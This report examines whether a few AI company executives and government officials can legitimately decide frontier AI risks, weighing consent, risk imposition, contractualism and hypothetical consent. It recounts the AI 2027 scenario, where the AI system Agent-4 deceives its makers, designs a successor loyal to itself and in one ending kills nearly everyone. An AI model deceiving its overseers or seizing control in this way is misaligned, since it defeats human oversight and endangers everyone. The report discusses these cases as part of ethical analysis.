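# Whether a Few Executives and Officials May Rightly Decide Humanity's Critical AI Choices

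## The decisions, the deciders and what legitimacy means

A small number of company executives and government officials make the main decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. They decide whether to train a stronger system, release it, or keep using one that has begun to behave suspiciously. Most of these choices are ordinary business or ordinary regulation. A few may be branch points, decisions that send advanced AI toward one of several very different futures. A wrong choice at a branch point could harm people who had no part in the decision and did not know anyone was making it. Philosophers call exposing others to a chance of harm "risk imposition", and it normally needs a justification whether or not the harm happens. This report is about one part of that justification, which is what, if anything, gives these few people the right to decide for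 everyone else.

### A vote of six to four

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed fictional account of a branch point. It forecasts the next few years of AI as a month-by-month story in which an invented American company, OpenBrain, leads and an invented Chinese one, DeepCent, is close behind. By October 2027, OpenBrain's research depends on an AI system called Agent-4. The company's safety researchers suspect that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times.

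The White House responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee made up of company leaders and several government employees. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the entire project depends on this one system, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets extra safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to continue.

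Many people with a stake in the result have no vote. Congress has subpoenaed administration officials and OpenBrain, but it has no seat among the deciders. European leaders, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, are holding summits to demand a pause. A fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The safety researchers get a hearing, but after losing the argument they can only hope they were wrong.

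According to a summary of the scenario by the AI Futures Project, which published it, the people who vote are OpenBrain's leaders and senior defence officials, and they would lose much of their power in a slowdown. A judge with that kind of stake in a case would have to step aside. The scenario mentions no such rule for the committee, and adopting one would probably leave no one to vote.

In the ending where work continues, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and in mid-2030 a later system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote a second ending, in which the committee, frightened and under public pressure, votes 6–4 to slow down. If the ten members are the same in both endings, two of them have changed their votes. Researchers then discover that Agent-4 has been lying, shut it down and build safer systems.

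Even in the happier ending, the public does not govern itself, because the superintelligence answers to an enlarged committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. A few of its members have fantasized about taking over the world. According to the AI Futures Project, the committee "thankfully" uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world, which is lucky for everyone else. Whatever right the committee had to decide, it had before anyone counted the votes, so it had the same right in both endings.

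The scenario is a worked example of ten people making a decision for everybody, with unclear evidence and little time. It is not evidence that such a vote is likely, and Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of the scenario guesswork.

### The same question put to real people

In November 2025 the journalist Anderson Cooper interviewed Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a handful of firms and individuals were making decisions about AI. Cooper asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?", referring to the head of the rival company OpenAI. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* also reports the first remark, and explains that Congress had passed no law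 requiring commercial AI developers to test their systems for safety, which left the companies and their leaders largely to police themselves.

The answer was candid, but it did not reduce Amodei's power. He proposes regulation as a remedy, which would move some of the decisions elsewhere. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) objected that the regulation he favours is conveniently the kind Anthropic can afford.

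*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) takes the complaint further, in response to a September 2026 essay in which Amodei urged the industry to slow down and proposed outside checks on it. Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei has a conscience and means what the essay says. But Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and Amodei, in Karpf's words, "is not worried enough to delay going public". On Karpf's argument, a person with a large stake in the result should not set the rules, however sincere they are. Amodei has acknowledged some of the commercial pressure, saying on a February 2026 podcast quoted by Rogelberg that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount" of it. The conflict of interest on the fictional committee therefore has a real counterpart, with money in place of military advantage.

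Altman has been less apologetic. In October 2026 he told Politico that people should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and the agency it gives them. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was referring to hacks, scams and misuse, and that he excluded the gravest dangers, such as humans seriously losing control of AI. He also disagreed with people who think the dangers justify leaving AI to a single company, which would then distribute the benefits to everyone else.

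Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, answered that nobody had elected Altman to make that trade, and that most people would refuse it if given a say. Altman's exclusion of the worst risks weakens this reply but does not defeat it. Somebody still has to judge where tolerable misuse ends and intolerable loss of control begins, for systems that nobody fully understands. If OpenAI makes that judgment for its own products, it is deciding how much danger other people will live with, even if its chief executive's views are moderate.

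Austin criticises the government as well as Altman. In September 2026 President Trump threatened AI companies with the state's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. Later that month the heads of the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It was "morally binding" but not a law, and it also gave federal approval for them to meet regularly on safety standards. Austin objects that the administration chose on its own what to permit and what it might later punish, without a statute, an open process or a public vote. Meanwhile OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a joint body to coordinate testing and incident reports. They say they have modelled it on the American securities industry's self-regulator, but Austin argues that the securities body works because a government commission oversees it, and the new body has no such overseer.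 Austin wants any eventual arrangement to be representative, transparent and accountable.

### The right to decide

Philosophers mostly use "legitimacy" to mean the right to make a decision for others. Authorization is the act or procedure by which people give someone that right. Both are easy to confuse with things that often accompany them.

Suppose a bookkeeper has access to a client's accounts in order to pay the client's bills. Without asking, the bookkeeper moves the client's life savings to a different bank, and a week later the old bank fails. The decision was excellent, and the client may well be grateful, but the savings belonged to the client, who had never given the bookkeeper the right to move them. If the new bank had failed instead, the bookkeeper would have acted with the same authority, and the problem would be obvious. The client can approve the transfer afterwards, but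 that would be a new decision, which the client might not be in a position to make after a catastrophe.

Gratitude is a form of acceptance, and political scientists often call public acceptance "legitimacy" too. Acceptance is worth measuring because governments that lack it tend not to last, but it does not establish a right to decide. People can trust a decider who has no such right. In *AI 2027*, after the vote to continue, public trust in the AI systems grows with every week that passes without treachery and peaks shortly before the systems kill nearly everybody. People can also resent a court that has every right to rule against them.

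Accounts differ on where the right to decide comes from. On procedural accounts, it depends on how deciders got their power and how they use it, for instance through a fair election, under a valid law, or after hearing the people affected. On outcome-based accounts, it depends on results. Roughly, one person has authority over others if those others do better under that person's decisions than under the available alternatives. The person must decide well reliably, so the bookkeeper's single lucky guess would not qualify.

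Both kinds of account run into difficulty at a branch point. An outcome-based case for authority is strongest when the deciders have a track record, as airline pilots do. The six members who vote to keep Agent-4 running have none, because nobody has faced this sort of decision before, and if they are wrong, they may get no second attempt to learn from. They could still argue that they are more likely than anyone else to decide correctly, but people would have to take that on trust. A procedural account works without a track record, but it must include which procedure to use and who takes part. The Oversight Committee acts reasonably for a committee, hearing both sides and taking a vote, but a fair vote doesn't give people the right to decide if they didn't already have it.

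In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) examines the power of online platforms, search engines and generative AI systems over how people deal with one another. Lazar argues that such power need not be abolished and can be proper if it meets all of three separate conditions: it aims at justified ends, follows legitimate procedures, and is held by those with the authority to use it. By that standard, the committee's ends are at least arguable and its procedure is passable, but its authority is the weak point.

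How much authority a decider needs presumably depends on how much power the decider holds. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) grades power over other people by its degree (how large and robust its effects on them are), its scope (how much of their lives it reaches) and its concentration (how many people are subject to it). Degree includes the risks the powerful expose others to as well as the harms and benefits they cause, so a company that runs a dangerous system without an accident has still exercised power over everyone it endangered. A decision to keep a system like Agent-4 running would score close to the maximum on all three measures.

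If we apply Lazar's requirement of authority to frontier AI companies as well as platforms, we face the awkward question of how an AI lab could count as democratically authorized. Its customers chose a product, and people who never used that product also bear the risk. Its shareholders chose directors to run a business. A government contract looks more promising because elected officials are indirectly responsible for it, but those officials may have had no mandate for anything this large.

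Election is only one of several ways to give someone authority, however, so the objection "nobody elected you" does not settle whether a decider is legitimate. Nobody elects surgeons, and in most countries nobody elects judges, yet few people consider them usurpers. A surgeon may operate because the patient agreed to that operation. A judge may pass sentence because a law created the office, set its limits and provided for removal. In both cases, the authority has a source, a limit and an end.

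### Three tests for a claim of authority

The same features give three tests for any claim to decide about AI on other people's behalf, whether the claim is based on a company charter, an election or an emergency.

The first is who gave the authority, which must come from someone who had it to give. The bookkeeper got it from the client. The Oversight Committee can point to a contract between the White House and OpenBrain, which may be enough for managing an American project. But neither party had the right to speak for Europeans or Indians, so neither could pass that right on to the committee.

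Legitimacy also depends on what the authority covers. Someone authorized to pay your bills is not thereby authorized to move your savings, even if moving them would be wise. A contract for overseeing a company might well cover budgets, security and release dates, but it would have to be read very generously to permit running a serious risk of an AI takeover. The people who would have to bear that risk also had no part in writing the contract.

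The last question is who can withdraw the decider's authority. The client can dismiss the bookkeeper tomorrow. In *AI 2027*, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off after employees protest. Karpf finds a related weakness in Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators, such as the testing organization METR, desks inside the company, and quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who holds that Anthropic, the party under inspection, can revoke any authority METR has over it.

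Withdrawal matters most when the decision is about handing control to a machine. Lazar suggests that an AI system its makers cannot effectively control may itself hold power over people. According to the story, the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of controlling their future is probably December 2027, two months after the committee's vote. From then on, the committee could not have taken back the control it had given away, even by a unanimous vote.

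## Consent to a risk that falls on everyone

The simplest way to get the right to endanger people is to ask them. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who does so. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would presumably say no, and the driver would have to wait.

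Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares this with the choice Sam Altman faced that August over whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5. He thinks Altman had a stronger duty of restraint than the driver, for three reasons. The driver's passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new AI model escapes human control. Altman's decision concerned eight billion people rather than the four in the taxi. The driver also asked permission, which Altman did not. The difference in scale supports Häggström's conclusion less clearly than he suggests, because a useful model may also do far more good than saving five minutes. OpenAI released GPT-5 and no catastrophe followed, but that good outcome does not make up for the lack of permission, just as the bookkeeper's luck did not.

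If the driver had dropped the passengers off and jumped the bridge alone, we might call it stupid, but the passengers would have no complaint. A theory that only adds up good and bad results has trouble explaining why. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that utilitarianism makes no moral distinction between taking a serious risk yourself and exposing someone else to it for the same benefit. A requirement of consent does distinguish the two cases. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering*, which examines who would have to agree before anyone deliberately altered the climate, holds that imposing a significant risk without consent is wrong unless something else justifies it.

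Medicine has the strictest rule on consent to risk. A surgeon who considers an operation well worth a 1% risk of death must still get the patient's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that this requirement lets one person with no expertise overrule many experts.

### Eight billion vetoes

When one patient refuses an operation, a hospital can cancel it and still treat the others, but a company that releases an AI model cannot exempt the people who object from its risks. If all 8 billion people had a veto, one refusal would be enough to stop the release, and there would be eight even if only one person in a billion refused.

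Drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, Häggström describes the resulting dilemma. If everyone affected may refuse, the rule in effect bans any project that affects many people, and the technological progress that made the world richer would stop. If some people may not refuse, they bear the risk without agreeing to it. Hansson would not call that informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

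Hansson also objects to extending the medical model because nobody can say precisely who is affected, and because informed consent asks people to accept or reject a finished proposal when they should help work out the alternatives. A worldwide vote on Agent-4, the suspect system in *AI 2027*, might have offered the public only the compromise that the company's chief executive devised.

Geoengineering is perhaps the closest parallel Häggström finds in the literature. Wong considers it practically impossible to get everyone's explicit consent to it. Some of the people affected are not born yet, and the science is too uncertain for anyone to be properly informed. Opting out may also be impossible, since a person who objects to particles in the stratosphere cannot avoid their effects.

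### Rights and compensation

Perhaps people should have a veto only over risks above a certain size. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked how slight a chance of harm could be and still violate someone's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) calls a right against any chance of harm at all untenable in practice, and such a right would presumably forbid driving past another person's house. Häggström observes that even crossing a street has a minute chance of leading to global catastrophe. Many philosophers still believe in a right against risk imposition, but Smith writes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024) that attempts to spell it out run into "notorious puzzles".

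Nozick's own solution relied on compensation. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he imagined a society without a state, in which one protection agency comes to dominate. The agency may stop outsiders from enforcing their rights themselves, because that puts others at great risk, but it must compensate the people it stops. A government that followed this reasoning could forbid a dangerous AI training run, but it might then owe money to the company that had been about to endanger people.

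Companies could instead be free to take risks as long as they pay anyone they harm. Motorists live under roughly this rule, backed by insurance. The rule fails for extinction because nobody would be left to pay or to collect. Companies could in principle pay everyone in advance. Suppose everyone would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million risk of death. Paying 8 billion people would then cost $80 billion, which a very large company might raise. At the same rate, a 2% risk would cost $200,000 per person, or $1.6 quadrillion in total, which is more than the world economy produces in ten years. People who refused the money would also still face the risk.

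### Before or after we know who dies

Contractualists keep something like the individual veto but disallow unreasonable uses of it. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it can be justified to each person, meaning that it follows a principle nobody could reasonably reject on their own behalf. Contractualists don't let many small complaints add up to outweigh one large one, so they would save one person from death before sparing any number of people a headache.

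Contractualists disagree about risk, and *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) sets out the dispute with a case from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. A safe vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. A risky vaccine would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand would die.

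We can judge the choice ex post, by the complaints people will have once the harm has happened. A dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so on this view we should use the safe vaccine. Or we can judge it ex ante, by each child's prospects beforehand. If full health scores 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the safe vaccine gives each child 8 and the risky one gives each an expected 9.99. Frick prefers the risky vaccine, because we could truthfully tell every child that we had done what was in that child's interest. Scanlon originally took the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting Frick.

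Rüger objects that the ex ante view gives ignorance too much weight. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. You must choose between a single shot that kills Zeta, who is in the weak box, and 25 shots that disfigure the others, leaving each at 9.5 on the same scale. On both views, you should spare Zeta. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage's expected score is about 9.62 with the fatal shot and 9.52 with the 25 others. On the ex ante view, you should therefore choose the fatal shot, even though the only change is that nobody knows who is in the weak box. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the view cannot explain why the eventual victims of a risky practice deserve compensation.

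The ex post view has the opposite problem, which is close to the veto problem. Almost any large and useful activity eventually kills somebody. *The Luckless and the Doomed* acknowledges that the view therefore seems to prohibit many things most of us think permissible.

Both views have trouble with AI catastrophe. Suppose that a drug and an AI model each give everyone on earth a one-in-a-million chance of death. The drug affects each person independently, so it will almost certainly kill about 8,000 people. The model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills no one. Ex ante, each person has the same complaint against both. Ex post, the drug may be harder to justify, because we know it will have victims. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* defends giving complaints that we know someone will have priority over complaints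 that perhaps no one will have. If that is right, a company might find it easier to justify risking extinction than causing the same expected number of scattered deaths, which seems backwards.

Frick's justification is also hard to apply to AI. The children in his example all faced the same odds and stood to gain the same cure. A dying patient whom a new AI system might save has much more to gain from the risk than a healthy ten-year-old, so we might not be able to tell both that it is in their interest. Even if we could, neither would have actually agreed to it, and we would be relying on the assumption that they would have agreed if asked.

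### A 2% risk, taken 35 times

Häggström calculates that if GPT-5 had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, releasing it would cause 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He does not treat this as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can give absurd results. On some estimates of the number of future people, even a one in 10³⁰ risk would mean trillions of expected lives lost, and by that reasoning nobody should cross a road. Expected deaths can also be too permissive a measure, because they do not allow for extra caution about very large disasters.

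The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. In it he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%, which comes to 160 million expected deaths.

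Some readers took this as a forecast. The following month Aaronson explained that it was not, and gave a separate estimate of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. That estimate also happened to be about 2%. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured continuing "with extreme caution".

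Aaronson's bargain was a single gamble for an enormous prize. A company that accepted a 2% risk of extinction with each new model would be making a much worse bargain. Häggström points out that the same limit would presumably apply to GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of their rivals. If each release carries a fresh 2% risk, humanity's chance of survival first falls below half at the 35th release, when it is 0.98^35, or about 49.3%.

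| Risk at each release | Expected deaths from one release | Chance of catastrophe within 35 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 0.0035% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 0.35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 3.4% |
| 2% | 160 million | 50.7% |

If the risks are independent, keeping the total risk of 35 releases down to 2% means that each can carry a risk of no more than about one in 1,700. If the whole danger came from a single flaw that would appear at the first release, later releases would add little risk. But companies release new models largely because the new models can do more than the old ones, so one safe release is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

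William Saunders, who worked on AI alignment at OpenAI for three years, expects companies to keep taking this kind of gamble as their systems improve. He writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom is probably too high, even for the 1945 Trinity nuclear test.

A Faust parameter also reflects only one person's preferences. Aaronson may risk his own life to learn the true theory of quantum gravity, but the same catastrophe would kill people who have no interest in the theory.

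### Use as consent

AI companies could reply that people consent to the risks by using the products. John Locke similarly argued that people tacitly consent to a country's laws by living there. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, recounts the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's objection that this makes the idea of consent meaningless, because the government then rules people who have not consented exactly as it rules people who have.

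Using a chatbot is better evidence of consent than living in a country, because a chatbot is easier to give up. But Singh's conditions for valid consent include acting freely, having true and complete beliefs about the matter, and not being misled by the other party. Software licences meet these conditions poorly because their terms are complicated and nobody can negotiate them, so accepting one to use a chatbot is hardly consent to a risk of extinction.

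Disclosing a danger does not secure people's consent to it, though the companies might cite their openness in their defense. In 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25%. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* gives the example of a Toronto fertilizer company whose chief executive announces that a new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. Nobody would think the announcement gave the company permission. A company also cannot disclose what it does not know. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it judged in its technical report that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that these risks needed further research.

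Even perfect disclosure to users would leave out everyone else. More than a billion people now use AI, but most of humanity has no agreement with an AI company, and a user who cancels a subscription is still exposed to the risk. A company can create that risk without having any customers. The committee in *AI 2027* was voting on the use of Agent-4 inside OpenBrain, and Häggström notes that real companies have to run their models internally to test them before release.

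A subtler argument infers consent from the risks people accept elsewhere, such as in the products they buy. Wong replies that people may apply different values outside the market and may change those values over time. The inference also needs an objective scale for comparing the risks, and whoever controls that scale could consent on everyone's behalf.

### The inventor's freedom

Aaronson has a blunter answer to those who ask who gave OpenAI and Google the right to release language models. He asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power, cars, radio and the internet, and what right anyone has to take AI away now that people have tried it. This argument is serious because a society that put every invention to a vote would probably be poorer and less free, and because objectors can be badly wrong. Aaronson, for example, blames the campaign against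 nuclear power for making the world more dependent on fossil fuels.

But an inventor's freedom has limits, which depend on how badly the invention could hurt people who want nothing to do with it. Aaronson accepts this for nuclear weapons. For AI, he suggests that curiosity should outweigh fear until the concrete harm reaches, say, 0.001% of what we accept from cars, power saws and toasters. That standard is sensible for products like toasters, which injure people a few at a time and leave a record to learn from. A technology that risks extinction could have an excellent safety record until it killed everyone.

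Nuclear power had a risk limit that did not depend on waiting for accidents. According to Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose people to a yearly risk of death no higher than about one in 10,000, roughly what they already accept in daily life, with a far lower target for the design. A 2% risk is 200 times that limit. A release with a one-in-a-million risk would be well under it, but a limit on each individual's risk does not account for whether everyone might die together.

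Inventors should therefore need consent to impose any risk above Starr's ceiling, and probably for much smaller risks when the harm is extinction. Häggström puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages, which would mean that AI companies passed that limit long ago. Others think the risk is much lower, but Häggström argues that developers should have to show that it is small before they release a model. Saunders would let them impose significant risks only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He suggests requiring an independent review and benefits perhaps ten times the harms, to allow for errors.

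Starr also thought that in a democracy, technologists should only measure a risk, and society should decide how much of it to tolerate. Khlaaf and West accuse the AI labs of doing both. They think the labs use extinction, which they regard as a speculative danger, to justify weaker safety standards, so one can accept their complaint without believing any of the alarming estimates.

### Elections and "public buy-in"

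Häggström concludes that informed consent, as doctors understand it, does not suit engineering projects that affect whole societies. He still thinks AI companies need the population's collective consent, both because of the risk of extinction and because their plans, if they succeed, are likely to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform the rest of society. He therefore calls for elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it, and wrote in August 2025 that "we have none of this".

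Two months later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The statement, quoted in full in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and prominent figures from the left and the right.

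Aaronson's inventor may go ahead unless someone has good grounds to stop them, whereas under the Statement nobody may go ahead until the public agrees. Scientists could not lift the ban by themselves, however sure they were that the system was safe. The ban covers development as well as release, so it would apply to a system like Agent-4 that never left the company. But the Statement does not define "strong", or say which public has to agree and how its agreement would be measured. A favourable opinion poll would show that people accepted superintelligence, but not that they had authorized it, and a referendum would come closer to authorization.

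No form of collective consent lets each person avoid a risk by refusing it, as a patient can avoid an operation. A voter who loses an election about AI risk is exposed to the risk anyway. Wong notes that philosophers still dispute whether a group's agreement can count as genuine consent. Voters in a democracy usually put up with losing because they may win next time and reverse the decision. If the majority has voted for a 2% risk of extinction, there is a 2% chance that the losing voters will never get that opportunity.

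## Hypothetical consent and trustees

A company cannot ask eight billion people for permission, but it can try to work out what they would say. The argument goes that many real refusals would be poor guides anyway, because some people misunderstand the risks and others own shares in a rival. People who knew the facts and had nothing personal at stake would surely accept some chance of catastrophe in return for cures, wealth and much longer lives. An executive who takes the gamble therefore does what everyone would have allowed, and so acts with permission.

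Permission of this sort is hypothetical consent, meaning permission a person would give under specified conditions. The executive can rely on it only if the imagined people would choose what the executive thinks they would, and if their choice binds real people.

The best-known agreement of this kind is John Rawls's original position. Rawls imagined people drawing up a social contract after temporarily forgetting who they are. They have ordinary tastes, talents and ambitions but don't know what these are, so nobody can hold out for rules that favour the gifted or the rich. Rawls argued that such people, each looking after their own interests, would choose the principles that everyone should have as much political liberty as is compatible with the same liberty for others, and that inequalities should exist only if they benefit the worst off.

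Rawls meant the veil of ignorance for choosing principles of justice, but it has an obvious appeal for AI. If a dying patient, a healthy ten-year-old and a chief executive did not know which of them they were, they would all face the same choice.

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because you did not know its value, and on Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. A court should not make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that you would have agreed on Monday. If you had actually signed a contract on Monday, the court would have a strong reason to enforce it, even though signing was a mistake.

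Dworkin grants that people often appeal to imagined agreements, and gives the example of two poker players who find mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, and the other, who is about to win, refuses. The first player can reasonably say, "You would have agreed to this before we started", but only because abandoning the hand is so plainly fair. He could make the same case without mentioning an agreement.

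If an AI company's gamble is plainly fair and sensible, its executives can explain why, and the imagined agreement adds nothing. But they would then be claiming authority from good results, which requires a record of reliable decisions that nobody has at a branch point. Dworkin objects only to treating imagined choices as contracts. Clayton (2015), in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*, points out that Dworkin used hypothetical choices in his own theory of justice.

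### The unconscious patient

Hypothetical consent does seem to matter in a hospital. If an unconscious patient will die without a blood transfusion, most of us think the doctor may give one without the usual consent because the patient would have agreed. Dworkin accepts this case because the patient was disposed to agree at the time and loses nothing when the doctor cannot ask.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, tries to explain what hypothetical consent contributes when the patient's reasons for agreeing, such as wanting to live, already seem enough to justify the transfusion. Enoch compares this patient with a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions on religious grounds. Even if survival would be just as good for her, giving her blood is more troubling. The doctor therefore needs to know whether a patient would agree,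 but it hardly matters whether the reason is fear of death, duty to a family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper.

Enoch then considers an unconscious man who would refuse treatment because he is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat him, because the man would like to be rid of his fear, whereas the Christian Scientist's faith is part of who she is. Enoch thinks hypothetical consent matters because it helps us avoid treating people in ways that violate their deepest commitments, a concern he calls "nonalienation".

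Consent also protects what Enoch calls "sovereignty", which means having the last word on matters that are yours to decide. He imagines asking for the salt at dinner and his daughter refusing to pass it, for the sake of his health. The decision is his, even though none of his deep commitments is at stake. Telling him that he would have declined the salt under better conditions would not answer his complaint. Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for nonalienation, but it cannot satisfy the concern for sovereignty.

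Enoch thinks that in politics we care about both, and he is especially sure that we care about sovereignty. A dictator who governed in line with everybody's deepest commitments would still be a dictator. Enoch therefore calls attempts to base political authority on hypothetical consent "hopeless".

The same objection applies to AI, because most of the people at risk are awake. They are hard to consult all at once, but many have spoken up unasked. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports that more than 133,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence. An executive who replied that the signers would think differently if they knew more would be overruling an actual refusal, as the daughter does with the salt.

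The doctor also has only one patient to understand, and can ask the family or check the patient's wallet for a card. An executive would have to know the deep commitments of eight billion people. Some of them presumably regard gambling with humanity's survival as a kind of sacrilege, and others would think it wrong to pass up the cures.

Like the unconscious patient, babies and unborn people cannot speak for themselves, but they have no settled commitments for anyone to respect. We can only ask what would be good for them, which is a question for a guardian.

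Another of Enoch's cases fits some AI decisions better. You are about to step onto a bridge without knowing it is unstable. A stranger who does not share your language holds you back because there is no time to wait for an interpreter. A company that shut down a dangerous system without consulting anyone could offer a similar defence. But the stranger may hold you only until you understand the danger, and the case does not justify pushing you onto the bridge on the grounds that you would probably enjoy the other side.

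### Two choosers, one gamble

Even if Dworkin and Enoch are both wrong and hypothetical consent can authorize a gamble, we still need to know what the hypothetical people would choose. That depends on how they feel about risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The condition is ordinary mortality, with about 170,000 deaths a day. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. In his simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it arrives and goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, and they can expect about 1,400 more years.

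Suppose a launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone immediately and otherwise gives each person an expected 1,400 more years of life. Suppose also, for simplicity, that without the launch everyone will live exactly 40 more years. Someone who maximizes expected years of life would accept the launch, because 0.8 × 1,400 is 1,120 years, which is more than 40. They would accept any risk below about 97%, the value of x at which (1 − x) × 1,400 equals 40.

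A maximin chooser picks whichever option has the better worst outcome. The worst outcome is 0 years with launching and 40 without it, so this chooser refuses to launch, and would refuse even if the risk were one in a billion. The two choosers know the same facts and are equally impartial. Rawls thought people in the original position would be cautious. Dworkin mentions critics who replied that only people with a conservative temperament, not natural gamblers, would choose as Rawls predicted.

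Even the maximin chooser's refusal depends on how we describe the choice. If people in the original position do not know their age or state of health, any of them might turn out to be one of the 170,000 who will die today whatever happens. The worst outcome is then 0 years with or without the launch, so maximin favors neither choice.

Most people presumably fall somewhere between these two choosers. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately, even though their expected number of years would stay the same. When he gives later years of life less weight to allow for this, the best launch date in his model is somewhat later, but people should still accept a good deal of risk.

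In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) found that a modest change in attitude can make a much larger difference when the benefit is wealth. In his example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year it is used. He says the risk figures are made up. A year of life is currently worth about six times what an average American consumes in a year. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should therefore stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, since 10% growth divided by 1% risk is ten.

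How soon they reach that point depends on their aversion to risk, which economists call gamma. If gamma is 1, the value of a year of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption. The value has to rise by 4, from 6 to 10, so consumption has to multiply by e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, over which the risk of extinction adds up to 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If gamma is 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer, after four and a half years and a 4% risk. If gamma is 3, the acceptable risk is 2%.

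If the yearly risk were 2%, people should stop when a year of life is worth five years' consumption. It is already worth six, so none of these choosers would start. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds a sharp divide around a gamma of 1, above which a benevolent planner tolerates very little risk of extinction however much faster the economy would grow. But Jones notes that even cautious people may accept large risks if AI also lowers death rates, because they would then be risking years of life to gain years of life.

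An impartial chooser has no natural value of gamma, and real people differ in how much risk they will accept. Jones expects the poor to be more willing to gamble than the rich, since they have more to gain from higher living standards. Bostrom says much the same of the old and the sick. People also care about more than their own years of life. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. If executives may decide the imagined chooser's values and tolerance for risk, they can obtain the chooser's permission for almost anything.

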